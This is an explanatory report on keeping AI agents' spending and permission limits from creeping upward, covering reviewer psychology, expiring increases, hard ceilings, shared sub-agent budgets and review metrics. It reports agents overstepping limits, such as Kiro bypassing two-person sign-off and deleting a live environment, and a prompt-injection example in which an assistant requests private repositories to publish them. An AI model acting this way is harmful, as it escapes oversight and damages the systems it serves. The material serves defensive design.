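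Having the same reviewer answer every request helps least. Someone who handles 20 requests a day answers about 5,000 in a working year, and is unlikely to remember in December what they approved for one agent in January. They might also get used to the rising figure. Changing reviewers makes it more likely that nobody remembers the $1,000, but a form that shows the history would help a new reviewer as much as an existing one.

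### How far bad luck can push a limit

The research agent does four runs a month at about $250 each, and its costs vary as much as those of coding runs. Suppose its average need stays the same, but in every month when it needs more than its limit, it asks for a standing increase of 10% and gets it. Chance variation in its costs can then start a series of increases, but it can't raise the limit very far.

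On these assumptions, the agent would go over a limit of $1,000 in nearly half of months, over $1,100 in about one month in four, over $1,210 in about one in eleven, and over $1,331 in about one in 43. The limit would typically reach $1,210 after about six months and $1,331 after about a year and a half. The next increase would then take more than three years. The exact figures depend on the runs being independent, but the slowdown should happen whenever average need stays the same, because each increase makes the next overrun less likely.

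A limit that has settled 20% or 30% above its starting point may only reflect the months when the agent happened to need the most. The agent then has more room than it usually needs, which is a minor problem. But twelve increases in a row are unlikely to be due to chance. Either the work is growing, or the agent uses more because the limit allows it.

The models tested in *EcoAgent-Bench* spent more on easy tasks as their budgets grew, which is some reason to expect agents to spend more when they can. A form that suggests a new limit based on projected spending could then create a loop, in which a higher limit leads to more spending, and more spending raises the projection and the next suggested limit. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens to agents under monthly limits. If it did, every request in the loop would look well supported, because the agent really would be about to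 reach its limit.

### Whether people overlook gradual change

The most obvious explanation is that people don't notice slow change. The best-known experiments on this are in *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009), but Bazerman no longer stands by them. They are still worth describing because people cite them often and their design is close to a reviewer's job.

In the first experiment, 76 people, mostly students, acted as auditors. They looked at photographs of a jar of pennies, each shown with an estimate of how much money was in it. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the truth. The jar always held about $10. Half the participants saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, then a jump to about $14. The other half saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round and reached the same amount in round 11. From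 round 11, both groups saw identical estimates for six rounds.

The group that saw the estimates rise gradually approved 52% of the inflated ones, and the group that saw a sudden jump approved 24%. In round 11, when the jump came, 26% of the gradual group and 3% of the jump group approved. By the last round, those figures had risen to 61% and 37%.

The creeping estimates closely resemble the budget example. Each was at most 5% above the one before, yet by the fourth round they were outside the 10% tolerance that participants were signing for. Comparing each estimate with the true value would have revealed the problem within four rounds, but comparing it only with the previous estimate would not have.

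Participants also had a financial reason to approve. Approving a $14 estimate paid 56 cents but carried a one-in-ten chance of a $5 penalty, for an average gain of about 6 cents. Refusing paid nothing. Gino and Bazerman meant this to resemble the incentives of auditors whose clients pay them. A budget reviewer rarely earns anything by approving, though refusing may lead to an argument with a colleague.

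The second experiment tested whether participants believed the estimates they approved. Another 74 people approved or refused estimates for twelve rounds, then estimated the contents of the jar themselves for four rounds and earned money only if they were close. Those who had seen the slow rise approved 43% of the inflated estimates, compared with 12% in the other group. Their own estimates averaged $11.14, compared with $10.23 in the other group. Their sense of the jar's contents had apparently shifted, but only about a quarter of the way from $10 to $14, so some of them must have approved figures they thought were too high.

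If these results were sound, they would suggest that a reviewer who watched a limit rise would come to see $2,000 as roughly normal and would approve some increases they privately doubted. But there are good reasons not to rely on them. The Atlantic (2025) reports that an internal Harvard investigation concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct "intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly" in four other papers. Gino denies any wrongdoing.

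The 2009 paper is listed on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors record where the data for each study came from. Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies. Bazerman, her only co-author on the paper, never had access to the raw data and doesn't have the data needed to reproduce the results. In February 2025 he added that he had taken part in a direct replication of one representative study, which did not confirm the original result, and that he had lost faith in the paper's claims.

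The 2009 result should carry almost no weight in designing a procedure, because one of its two authors has disowned it. None of this proves that anyone made up the data, and one failed replication can't show that people always notice gradual change. Other joint work by the two has also failed to replicate. FORRT lists a failed replication of a paper they wrote with three colleagues, on whether signing a form at the top makes people more honest, and the journal has retracted that paper. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* reports another failure, on how people judge the ethics of a decision that happens to turn out badly.

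Research with professional auditors points the other way. *Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things* (Rose, Rose, Suh and colleagues, 2020) reports one study of whether financial executives would misreport earnings and another in which auditors evaluated the executives' decisions. In some versions, the wrongdoing developed in steps, with a minor and harmless breach of the rules before the misreporting. This didn't change the auditors' judgments, but they saw a higher risk of fraud when the chief financial officer set a negative tone.

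The auditors were no more lenient towards misconduct that had built up in steps, which is mildly reassuring for a budget procedure. But they were no more suspicious of it either, so a reviewer who sees a history of small increases may not treat it as a warning. The study also tested a narrower case, one small breach followed by a large one, which is quite different from twelve increases of equal size. Rose and colleagues conclude that people should question many common assumptions about the slippery slope.

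Other experiments test whether people's own behaviour gets worse in small steps, which bears more on whoever files the requests than on the reviewer. Their results also conflict. In research described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, people cheated at double the rate of the other groups when their opportunities to cheat started small and grew. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* found the opposite in four experiments, where participants were more likely to commit severe corruption when the chance came abruptly than when it followed minor forms of corruption. The tasks differed, and it is hard to say which is closer to the situation of an engineer who pads a budget request by $20 and gets away with it.

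There is no good evidence on whether reviewers overlook slow increases in a limit, but there is reason to guard against them either way. Participants in Gino and Bazerman's study could at least see the jar. A new reviewer whose form shows only a limit of $2,593 and a request for 10% more can't tell that the limit was originally $1,000, however alert they are. Adding the original limit to the form is easy, and it would help whether or not people are bad at noticing gradual change.

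### Whether a small approval leads to a larger one

A ratchet could also speed up if approving one increase made a reviewer more willing to approve a bigger one. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect, after an experiment Freedman and Fraser reported in *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966). They telephoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked a few questions about the soaps they used. Three days later they phoned again and asked to send five or six men into the women's homes for two hours to go through the cupboards and list the household products. About 53% of the women who had answered the earlier questions agreed, compared with 22% of those who received only the second request.

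In a second experiment, Freedman and Fraser asked residents to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign in their front gardens. Only 17% of those approached for the first time said yes, compared with 76% of those who had earlier agreed to display a tiny sign about safe driving.

These numbers are striking, but later reviews that pooled many foot-in-the-door experiments generally found a small effect, and many of the individual experiments found none. A budget reviewer also differs from someone doing a stranger a favour, because the money isn't theirs and judging requests is their job. The reviewer might instead feel pressure to be consistent. If they approved $100 for an experiment in March, refusing $110 for it in April may feel like admitting a mistake. This is a guess, but if it is right, the pressure would be weaker for a different reviewer in April, so changing reviewers could help a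 little.

Small increases can add up to a large one without the foot-in-the-door effect, even if reviewers are no more willing to approve the twelfth request than the first. If the effect does operate on budgets, the danger is that later requests grow from 10% to 20% or 30%, though a 15% threshold would then start to catch them.

### Requests that stay just under the threshold

The calculations so far assume that the agent happens to ask for 10%, but people who know where a threshold is tend to shape their requests around it. The clearest evidence comes from public purchasing. In *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, Palguta and Pertold (2017) studied a Czech reform that let officials choose which firms could bid on public contracts with an expected value below certain thresholds. After the reform, contracts bunched just below those thresholds. This manipulation was associated with a threefold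 increase in the chance that the contract went to a firm with anonymous owners.

Purchasers can also stay under a threshold by splitting one purchase into several. US federal purchasing rules forbid officials to do this merely to avoid a limit, which suggests the problem is familiar. Splitting a budget request takes very little effort. Three successive increases of 14.5% raise the research agent's budget from $1,000 to $1,501, and each is under the 15% threshold, whereas a single request for 50% would have gone to closer review.

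The Czech officials presumably had something to gain, and an agent may not. It might split a request innocently, by asking each time for the cost of the next experiment without planning further ahead. It could also learn the threshold without being told. If software instantly approves requests for $140 but delays requests for $160, an agent that remembers past requests can infer roughly where the threshold is, and if it is under pressure to finish, it has a reason to stay below it. No published study seems to have looked for bunching in agents' budget requests, though the approval log would contain the data needed to find it.

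Splitting appears in the log as several requests close together for the same work, while an ordinary ratchet appears as single modest requests for different work, spread over many months. An organisation that adds up an agent's increases over the past week will catch most splitting but miss the ratchet.

### What happens to authority that people give to agents

The closest evidence from AI agents concerns permissions. For *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 695 reported failures involving people and deployed agents from two public AI incident databases and sorted them into 12 types. In one type, "overextension of delegated authority", permissions or decisions that a user delegated for one purpose gradually extend into broader activities. They describe a grant that stays available after the conditions behind it have changed, without anybody renewing,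 narrowing or revoking it. This description also fits a standing increase granted for an experiment that has since finished.

They found this in 44 of the 695 cases, or about 6%. In 28 of them the agent was working largely on its own, and in the other 16 a person was involved at each step. In one case, in December 2025, an engineer at AWS assigned Amazon's coding agent Kiro to fix a bug. Kiro inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the two-person sign-off normally required for changes to live systems. It decided to delete and recreate the environment, and an AWS service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours. According to Wang and colleagues, this was at least the second such disruption within months, and AWS tightened its review requirements only afterwards.

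In the Kiro case, the agent received all of the engineer's access at once, so the case isn't a ratchet, but it shows why leftover authority is dangerous even when unused. The access was appropriate for the engineer and did no harm until an agent used it for a different job. Likewise, a $3,138 limit that the research agent no longer needs does no harm until a run goes wrong.

A related type, which the researchers call accumulated behavioural drift, covers 56 cases. In one, customers persuaded a Claude-based agent running an office vending business to set prices to zero and give away goods, much as Anthropic's staff had persuaded Claudius to sell below cost. The business went broke in three weeks. Like this agent, a supervisor model answers requests, and it faces similar pressure when the same owner asks every month. Starting a new conversation for each request, with the approval log included,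 would remove at least the pressure that comes from a long conversation.

These counts don't measure how common either problem is, because both databases record publicly reported failures. Wang and colleagues say this about their own numbers. Gradual problems are probably especially likely to go unreported. In 261 of the cases, an agent went beyond the user's request within a single task, about six times as many as involved authority spreading over time. Overreach within one task may be more common, but it is also easier to notice, because something visibly goes wrong at a particular moment, which doesn't happen when a limit drifts upwards.

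According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had, by June 2026, written at least one standing rule that lets the agent run some shell commands without asking. A shell command is a typed instruction to the computer, and it can do almost anything the user can. The share was growing by about one percentage point a week, which is fast for a setting that users have to write by hand.

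Most of these rules are very broad. Anthropic found that 5% of users allow any shell command. Another 43% allow programs such as Python or Node, which has much the same effect because those programs can run anything. It also found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

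Writing such a rule is much like granting a standing increase. A user tired of answering the same prompt makes one decision that replaces all the later ones. The rule then stays in the settings file after the project it was written for ends, because it causes no trouble and nobody has a reason to delete it. A reviewer tired of the research agent's monthly requests is similarly tempted to grant a standing $300.

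Claude Code's auto mode now ignores the broadest rules while it is on but leaves them in the settings file, so they apply again as soon as the user changes mode. The same could happen with budgets. If an organisation freezes all limits at their original level during a bad quarter and later lifts the freeze, every old increase comes back at once, including those for work that ended long ago.

The comparison is limited because neither the incident counts nor the figures on permission rules measure budgets. The share of people with at least one rule also tends to rise as people use the product for longer, even if they choose each rule carefully. Nor can the figures show how many of the rules were mistakes. A developer who runs the same tests fifty times a day is right to stop approving them one by one. The figures do show that a great many people make permissions permanent when they can, and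 that they often choose broader ones than the task needs.

### When a higher limit is justified

A rising limit can be what the organisation wants. Suppose the research agent was doing 40 runs a month at $25 each when its limit was $1,000. If it now does 125 runs at the same price, it needs about $3,125, and the limit has risen in line with the work. If it still does 40 runs, each one now costs about $78. There could be a good reason for that too, such as larger simulations or more expensive machines, but somebody should know what it is. A reviewer can't distinguish these cases from the limit and the number of increases alone.

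The original limit may also have been wrong. Whoever set it probably had little to go on, because people and models both predict agents' usage badly. If the $1,000 was a guess for a trial project, the first few increases may have been corrections, and a reviewer who compares every later request with it would be using a number that was never right. A ratchet occurs when the limit reaches $2,000 a month without anyone considering whether the work is worth that much, so an organisation that makes that judgment and then raises the comparison point on purpose hasn't suffered one.

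Even well-founded increases can leave a limit too high when demand later falls. Suppose the research agent's project really did grow for six months, justifying a limit of $1,772, and then the main experiment finished and the project's needs dropped to $600. The agent stops asking for increases, so no form reaches a reviewer and the limit stays at $1,772. The unused allowance costs nothing while the agent behaves normally, but if the agent gets stuck repeating a failed run, it can spend $1,772 in a month before the limit stops it, nearly three times what its work requires.

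## Putting a ceiling and an expiry date on increases

Increases do little lasting harm if the limit has a hard ceiling, each increase expires on a set date, and a year's increases can't exceed a set total. Whoever sets up the procedure should choose the ceiling first, then the baseline beneath it, then the terms on which temporary increases expire, and finally the yearly cap and a separate, slower way to change the baseline. The research agent's settings might look like this (the amounts are illustrative).

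| Safeguard | Setting for the research agent | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard ceiling | $1,500 in any month | Head of finance |
| Baseline | $1,000 a month | The agent's owner and a finance colleague, at a quarterly review |
| Temporary increase | The amount needed, until the task or the month ends | The reviewer, or software for small amounts |
| Cap on all increases | $1,000 a year | Head of finance |
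| Rise in the baseline | At most 20% a year | Head of finance |

While the baseline stays at $1,000, this agent can cost at most $13,000 a year, even if a reviewer approves every request. With standing increases of 10% a month, it would cost about $23,500.

### A ceiling that software enforces

Nobody who answers requests should be able to raise the hard ceiling. A ceiling of $1,500 would end the series of 10% increases after four, because the fifth would bring the limit to $1,611. The ceiling should be roughly what the organisation could afford to lose if the agent wasted it all, because the ceiling matters most when review has already failed. Fifty agents with a ceiling of $1,500 each could spend $75,000 in a month, so an organisation that can't afford that also needs an overall ceiling.

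A spending ceiling works only if something stops the agent from exceeding it. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a system in which everything an operator could inspect looked correct, but nothing enforced the limit. Its developers say they could have discovered this only by asking which test fails if someone deletes the enforcement, and they didn't ask until they had finished the paper's proofs. *Concordat* had a similar fault in version 0.0.3, which let agents continue after their dollar budget had run out. The next release fixed it. A simple check is to give a test agent a $5 ceiling and see whether it can spend more than that.

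Whether a spending cap holds also depends on when the software checks it. *Token Budgets* compared several ways of capping an agent's spending. Tools that added up dollars after each call to a model let one call go over the cap before they refused the next. Software that reserved the most a call could cost before sending it never went over. However, the simplest version set aside four to six times what the calls actually cost. If a call costs $1 and the software reserves $5, an agent with $4 left has to stop. The guarantee also fails for some reasoning models, because the usual cap on reply length doesn't cover the hidden reasoning tokens that providers bill for. For those models, the main cap has to be the provider's setting for how much the model may reason.

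### A baseline from past runs

The baseline should come from what the agent's past work has cost, because expert estimates of how long a task will take are unreliable. Bai and colleagues found that 6.7% of the coding tasks that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task they expected to take over an hour. Clearer instructions may not make costs more consistent either. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* tested many versions of the same task descriptions, and none widened or narrowed the spread in cost between identical runs. The spread was easy to predict, however, so a few months of records should be a better guide than a careful guess.

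With four runs a month, setting the research agent's baseline at $1,210 instead of $1,000 would cut the requests caused by chance from five or six a year to about one. That would save the reviewer only about 15 minutes a year, and a stuck agent could waste another $210 every month. The $1,000 baseline therefore seems better unless the agent's waiting time is expensive.

### Increases that end by themselves

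Software should remove whatever is left of a temporary increase when it ends. The right size for an increase is easier to estimate once work is under way. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that forecasts how many tokens a run still needs and updates the forecast after each call to the model. It was tested on recorded runs of 240 tasks with six models. Its forecasts before a task started were slightly worse on average than those of the best rival method, but after some calls had finished, its error in forecasting the rest of the task was about 28% lower. In replays of the recorded runs, budgets based on the forecasts used 21.3% fewer tokens than fixed budgets while completing the same share of runs. Live agents might behave differently under a changing budget, but the result favours requests made late in a task, with measured token use per step, over a large allowance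 at the start.

### How elastic least privilege works

The most detailed design for increases that expire concerns access rights rather than money. Least privilege is the security principle that a program should hold only the permissions its job requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes an elastic version, in which an agent's permissions expand for a task and then return to their earlier level.

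Proposals to charge for access are older than AI agents. A 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, suggested giving people tokens to spend on access to classified documents, with riskier access requiring more tokens. In a later scheme, each person's budget expired at the end of a round, and its designers worried that people would spend what was left rather than lose it. Parkinson and colleagues use a budget that refills continuously.

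Each agent starts with a baseline of permissions. Its owner sets an "envelope", the most it may hold without a change of policy, and the organisation's security team sets a ceiling that forbids dangerous combinations, such as being able to read untrusted text, see private data and publish in the same session. The agent can get extra permissions, up to the envelope, from the software that issues them, and it pays for them by the minute.

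In the illustration, permission to read one code repository has a power of 1, permission to write to it 3, and permission to administer it 9. To set the price, the software multiplies the power by a factor that grows as the session nears a forbidden combination, and by a hardening factor that rises with repeated requests.

The charges come out of a budget that refills at a steady rate up to a maximum. If the budget reaches zero, the software withdraws every extra permission at once.

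Each permission is a lease with an end time, and stronger permissions end sooner. The longest lease is 60 minutes divided by the permission's power, so an agent can hold a read permission for an hour and a write permission for 20 minutes. The agent can also give a permission back early, which stops the charge.

If the budget can't support a request that is otherwise allowed, the request goes to the owner. Later requests are added to it, so the owner makes one decision instead of many.

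If the owner approves a top-up, the software adds exactly what the approved permissions will cost. The agent can spend this credit only on those permissions and only in the same task, and any remainder expires with the leases.

The hardening factor is

h = 1 + λ Σ 2^(−Δt/T)

where Δt is the time since each earlier request, T is the half-life, after which an earlier request counts half as much, and λ sets how strongly requests count. The sum includes refused requests. Parkinson and colleagues use λ = 0.25 and T = 30 minutes. If an agent makes three requests at ten-minute intervals, the first two are 20 and 10 minutes old when the third arrives. They contribute 2^(−20/30) ≈ 0.63 and 2^(−10/30) ≈ 0.79, so h ≈ 1 + 0.25 × 1.42 ≈ 1.36, and the third request costs 36% more than it would have alone.

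Their worked example is a coding assistant with a budget of up to 600 units that refills at 5 units a minute. To repair a failing build, it gets read permission, which uses 1.5 units a minute. After six minutes it finds the fault and asks for write permission, which raises the rate to 14 units a minute. Six minutes later it finishes and gives both permissions back, having used 93 units. Asking for both at the start and holding them for 20 minutes would have used 240.

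In another task, a message in a public repository contains a hidden instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. The assistant starts asking for access to one private repository a minute. It gets access to eight before the budget is too low for another. The next 22 requests reach the owner as a single request to read 22 private repositories, although the job is only to summarise messages. The budget then runs out, and the software withdraws access to the eight repositories. The ceiling, rather than the budget, prevents the assistant from publishing the code, because it doesn't allow the permission that publishing requires.

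Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers in this example to show how the design behaves, and they ran a short simulation rather than an experiment. Nobody has shown that a real agent would notice the prices and choose the cheaper plan. The researchers call this the central question and propose comparing agents that only see prices with agents that also face an enforced budget.

### Translating it to money and compute

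Leases apply almost directly to compute, because an agent holds a rented machine for a time, much as it holds a permission. Two extra machines for five hours would use 10 machine-hours of the budget, and a machine returned early would stop counting against it. With money, a lease can't recover what the agent has already spent, so it can only end the permission to spend the rest.

The research agent might have a fund for small automatic increases that holds at most $100 and refills at about $3.33 a day, or $100 every 30 days. A cap that resets on the 1st of the month would let the agent take $100 on the 31st and another $100 the next day. The refilling fund would allow about $107 over those two days. If the fund held $60 and the agent needed $85 for experiment 4, the request would go to a person. If that person approved it, the software would add $85 that only experiment 4 could use and that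 would expire on the 30th. To enforce the restriction to experiment 4, the software needs a record of which experiment each machine is being used for.

The limit on exposure is also more useful for money. Parkinson and colleagues point out that their budget limits how long an agent holds a permission, not how much harm it does, since an agent can leak a secret in seconds. With money, most of the loss is the extra amount spent. Two of their conditions still apply. All spending has to pass through the software, so the agent can't have a company card saved elsewhere. Permission to spend also has to end quickly once withdrawn, whereas Snowflake's cut-off can lag by hours.

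### Whether it stops a ratchet

The design handles a burst of requests in one afternoon well, but it does much less about an agent that asks for 10% more every month. With a 30-minute half-life, a request from 30 days ago is 1,440 half-lives old and adds nothing to the price, so the twelfth monthly request costs no more than the first.

A longer half-life would help discourage monthly requests. With a half-life of 90 days, the third monthly request would have a price multiplier of 1.36, the same as the third request in the ten-minute example, and the twelfth would have a multiplier of about 1.89. But an agent that makes four requests a day would eventually pay about 130 times the normal price. An organisation that wants to discourage both rapid and monthly requests needs two counts, a fast one for all requests and a slow one for, say, those above $50.

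The larger gap is in the guarantee. Parkinson and colleagues show that between times t₀ and t₁, an agent's extra authority, multiplied by how long it holds it, can't exceed

b + r(t₁ − t₀) + Δ

where b is the budget at the start, r is the refill rate and Δ is the total of the top-ups the owner approved. In the money version, a full fund and a year of refills give the research agent at most $100 + $1,200 = $1,300 in extra spending, plus Δ. The software enforces the $1,300 however the agent behaves, but nothing in the formula limits Δ. An owner who approves $100 every month adds $1,200, and one who approves $300 adds $3,600. The envelope limits how much the agent holds at any moment, but the owner could keep it at the top of the envelope all year.

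The guarantee therefore doesn't limit the increases that people approve, and these are also what cause a limit to ratchet upward. An annual cap on all increases, whether software or a person approved them, closes this gap. With the $1,000 cap in the table, an agent that gets $100 every month starting in January reaches the cap in October. The November request then goes to the baseline review, where someone has to decide whether the work is worth $1,100 a month. The owner should get a warning at $800 so that the review can happen before the agent has to stop.

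### Changing the baseline slowly

Parkinson and colleagues have a separate procedure, which they call plasticity, for recurring needs. If an agent has borrowed the same permission in a set share of its recent tasks, the software proposes that the owner add it to the baseline. The software also proposes removing baseline permissions that the agent hasn't used. They stress that repeated use is evidence that the agent needs a permission, but not that holding it permanently is safe. A separate policy can therefore forbid an agent from permanently holding a permission that it may borrow for an hour.

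Proposals to cut the baseline would be especially valuable for budgets because nobody would otherwise ask for a cut. If a project ended and the research agent had a limit of $1,772 but needed only $600, an automatic check would detect the unused $1,172 and propose a cut.

Proposals to raise the baseline can still add up to a large increase. If the research agent needed an extra $100 in three of the last four months, the software would propose raising the baseline from $1,000 to $1,100, which is reasonable. But if the baseline rose 10% every quarter, it would reach $3,138 in three years, instead of the one year that monthly increases would take. Parkinson and colleagues concede that individually reasonable increases can accumulate and say that owners must review proposals over time, but they don't explain how owners would notice the accumulation.

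One way to deal with this is to limit how fast the baseline can rise. At 20% a year, it would take nearly four years to double. The review should also show the original baseline and the reason for every change since. It should take place on a fixed date, not while an agent is waiting, and include someone who doesn't answer the agent's ordinary requests. It may also help to let the baseline expire once a year, so that keeping it at $1,200 requires a decision, just as raising it did. If the owner forgets to renew it, the agent falls back to the original $1,000 and can still work.

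### Letting an agent earn a higher limit

Some organisations would rather raise an agent's limit as it builds a good track record. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) formally analyses what such a scheme can guarantee but reports no measurements.

In this model, the user sets a ceiling when granting authority, and only a new grant from the user can change it. Below the ceiling, the agent's authority can fall at any time but can rise only if specified evidence supports it. For a budget, the limit in force is the smaller of the ceiling and the amount the evidence supports.

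The agent may produce the evidence used to raise its own limit. Suppose the research agent's monthly limit rises by $100 for every 20 runs it finishes without an error. The agent chooses its runs, so it could finish 20 easy ones, whether or not it meant to raise its limit. Zhang and Zhang show that if an agent can produce all the qualifying evidence itself, the ceiling is the only guaranteed limit. An organisation that starts this agent at $1,000 under a ceiling of $1,500 should ask on the first day whether it could afford $1,500. Earned increases don't reduce the worst case, but they are still worth using because they may keep typical spending down.

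A tighter guarantee needs evidence the agent doesn't control, such as a signature from somebody who used the results or a separate evaluator's rerun of a sample of the experiments. Zhang and Zhang also suspend a grant when the agent changes in a way the user didn't anticipate, such as a switch to another model. That seems right for budgets, because one model's record of careful spending is weak evidence of how its replacement will spend.

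Zhang and Zhang warn that earned authority can only grow unless something reduces it, because the evidence an agent has produced doesn't expire. They suggest removing any authority the agent hasn't used for a certain number of steps. This works for access rights, but with a budget it could give the agent a reason to spend up to its limit to keep the limit from falling. A fixed end date is safer for earned budget increases.

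### Why sub-agents must share the parent's budget

An agent can get around all of these caps by starting more helpers, if each helper has its own budget. The rule in *Concordat* prevents this by taking a helper's allowance out of the budget of the agent that started it. If the research agent has $1,000 and gives a helper $200, it keeps $800. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so giving a helper −$200 would have left the research agent with $1,000 − (−$200) = $1,200. The corrected version accepts only finite amounts of zero or more.

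*L3M* (2026), a system for running agents that can extend themselves, treats a child agent's budget as a loan from its parent. The loan can't exceed what the parent has left, and it is returned when the child retires. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), the budget is set when the session starts, the agent can't negotiate it, and ceilings can only decrease from parent to child. Under any of these rules, a child that runs short has to ask its parent, and a person is asked only when the parent runs short too. This is better than sending each child's request to the reviewer separately, since five requests for $20 look smaller than one for $100. Retries should count against the same budget. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) charges every retry and change of plan to the parent's budget.

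Helpers that share one budget can also overspend by acting at the same time. If two helpers both see $50 left and each spends it, the total goes $50 over. *Token Budgets* reports an experiment in which helpers sharing an unprotected counter overspent in all 30 runs. When a lock allowed only one helper to use the counter at a time, they overspent in none of the runs.

Splitting the budget first doesn't always prevent overspending, as Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*. Suppose the research agent splits a $100 increase equally between two helpers. The first helper orders a $50 machine, but the reply gets lost. After a while the software treats the order as failed and returns the $50 to the research agent, which passes it to the second helper. The second helper has already spent its own $50 and now spends this too. Then the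 first order goes through after all, so the helpers have spent $150 of a $100 increase, even though each step looked correct.

Zhu and Wang therefore keep the money reserved, however much time passes, until there is reliable proof that the order did or didn't go through. The same applies when a temporary increase expires on the 30th. Expiry stops new orders but can't cancel one the agent has already sent, so the software should return only money that no open order could still use.

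### What strict limits cost

Every safeguard here will sometimes stop useful work. Parkinson and colleagues note that a budget that is too small makes an agent useless, and one that is too large removes the resistance. An attacker could also drain the budget to block legitimate work. If proof that an order failed never arrives, Zhu and Wang would write off the reserved $50, even if nobody spent it.

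A test of *Concordat* gives some idea of what happens when software refuses an agent. The agents handled airline bookings for simulated customers, who at first pushed back when asked to confirm a change. An ordinary agent, told to get a clear "yes" first, made changes without it in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5. The Concordat agent made no unconfirmed changes, because the software withheld the tools for changing bookings until the customer said yes. It completed slightly fewer tasks, 105 against 112, though the gap could be due to chance. In 11 of the 13 runs that only the ordinary agent passed, the Concordat agent handed over to a person after the customer repeatedly refused.

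The developer then added three sentences telling the agent to explain what it needed and ask again. With a different model, GPT-4.1, the Concordat agent completed 22 of 50 tasks and the ordinary agent completed 20. Because the model also changed, we can't tell whether the instructions helped, but adding them takes little effort. An agent at its budget limit needs similar instructions, for example to save its work, report what remains and move to a task that fits within its remaining budget.

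Strict limits also lead people to ask for too much at the start. This has long happened on shared computing clusters, where users have to state in advance how much time or memory a job needs, and the system may kill a job that goes over. *Rethinking High Performance Computing Platforms* (2017) describes users who lose a job this way and then set the next limit far too high. *Considering Time in Designing Large-Scale Systems for Scientific Computing* (2015) reports that 60% of jobs at NERSC, a US research computing centre, needed only half the time their users had requested. More recently, *Enabling users to work sustainably on shared institute computing resources* (Eich, Erdmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than half of the jobs on a physics cluster in Aachen used even 50% of the memory requested.

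These are people's requests, and agents left to themselves tend to underestimate what they need. But the people who configure agents will also learn to pad requests if a $30 shortfall loses them a weekend. Hardening adds to the incentive to ask for everything at once. Three $20 requests at ten-minute intervals would use about $71 of the fund, compared with $60 for a single request covering all three. Parkinson and colleagues partly offset this by charging for permissions the agent holds but doesn't use. For money, the software could charge the fund for the whole increase and return the unspent part when the task ends, so a padded request would at least tie up allowance that the agent might want for something else.

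A gentler remedy, used on the Aachen cluster, is to show users how much memory their similar past jobs used. A budget form could likewise show that the agent's last five increases averaged $100 and that it spent $60 of each. It also helps to limit the harm a low estimate can do. The agent's owner has less reason to pad a request if the agent saves its work at the limit and a second request gets an answer the same day.

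People also find ways around limits. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe users who split work between two agents, one of them running a cheap model. This keeps spending down, though not necessarily in the most efficient way. Other workarounds defeat the limit, such as moving a job to a colleague's agent that has allowance left or paying for it from a personal account. The original agent then appears to stay within its limit while the spending continues where nobody measures it.

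Explaining a refusal should make this less tempting. In the elastic design, the software reports whether the ceiling, the envelope or the budget blocked a request, and lists any cheaper option. For the research agent, the message might state that the annual cap has run out, that the baseline review is on the 15th, and that the remaining four runs would fit within next month's allowance.

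## Testing whether reviewers still review

An annual cap and a hard ceiling limit how much money careless reviewers can waste, but an organisation that relies on people to refuse bad requests still needs to know whether they do. The approval rate, the share of requests that reviewers approve, is the easiest number to collect, but the organisation can learn very little from it.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests should be refused, and reviewers wrongly refuse 1% of the other 980, or about 10. Reviewers who catch 13.6% of the bad requests, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, approve about 17 of the 20 and 98.7% of all requests. Reviewers who catch 80% approve 4 of the 20 and 97.4% of all requests. The approval rates differ by only 1.3 percentage points, although the careless reviewers approve about four times as many bad requests.

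Luck can easily hide a gap that small. A reviewer who answers 20 requests a day gets about 400 in a month. A careless reviewer would refuse about 5 of them and a careful one about 10, but either number could be two or three higher or lower by chance.

A high approval rate may also mean that the requests are good. If only 5 in 1,000 deserved refusal, the careful reviewers would approve 98.6%, about the same share as the careless reviewers approved when 20 in 1,000 were bad. The rate is more informative when a filter has already removed most of the good requests. In a queue of 25 requests with 16 bad ones, the careless reviewer would approve about 91% and the careful one about 48%. But the organisation can interpret the rate this way only if it knows roughly how many bad requests are in the queue.

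### Measures an ordinary log can supply

Five other figures are more useful, and software can compute all of them from records it should be keeping anyway.

| Measure | How to compute it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Decision time against length | Median seconds from opening a request to deciding it, separately for short and long requests | Long requests take no longer than short ones |
| Refusals by size | Refusals divided by requests, in bands such as under $50, $50 to $200 and over $200 | Equally few refusals in every band |
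| Share cut down | Approvals for less than the agent asked, divided by all approvals | Close to zero for months |
| Share left unspent | What remains when an increase ends, divided by the amount granted | Often above a third |
| Limit ratio | Current limit divided by original limit | 1.5 or more |

The warning levels are rough judgments, since nobody has published normal values for budget requests.

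Decision time is worth comparing with the length of the request because a fast reviewer may simply be good at the job. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approvals stay constant, or that don't rise as the agent's work gets more complicated. Suppose a reviewer's median time in January is 70 seconds for short requests and 180 for long ones, and by June the medians are 25 and 30. Practice could explain some of the speed, but probably not why long requests now take almost as little time as short ones. Length should include the evidence on the form as well as the agent's explanation. Medians work better than averages because reviewers sometimes leave a request open while they do something else.

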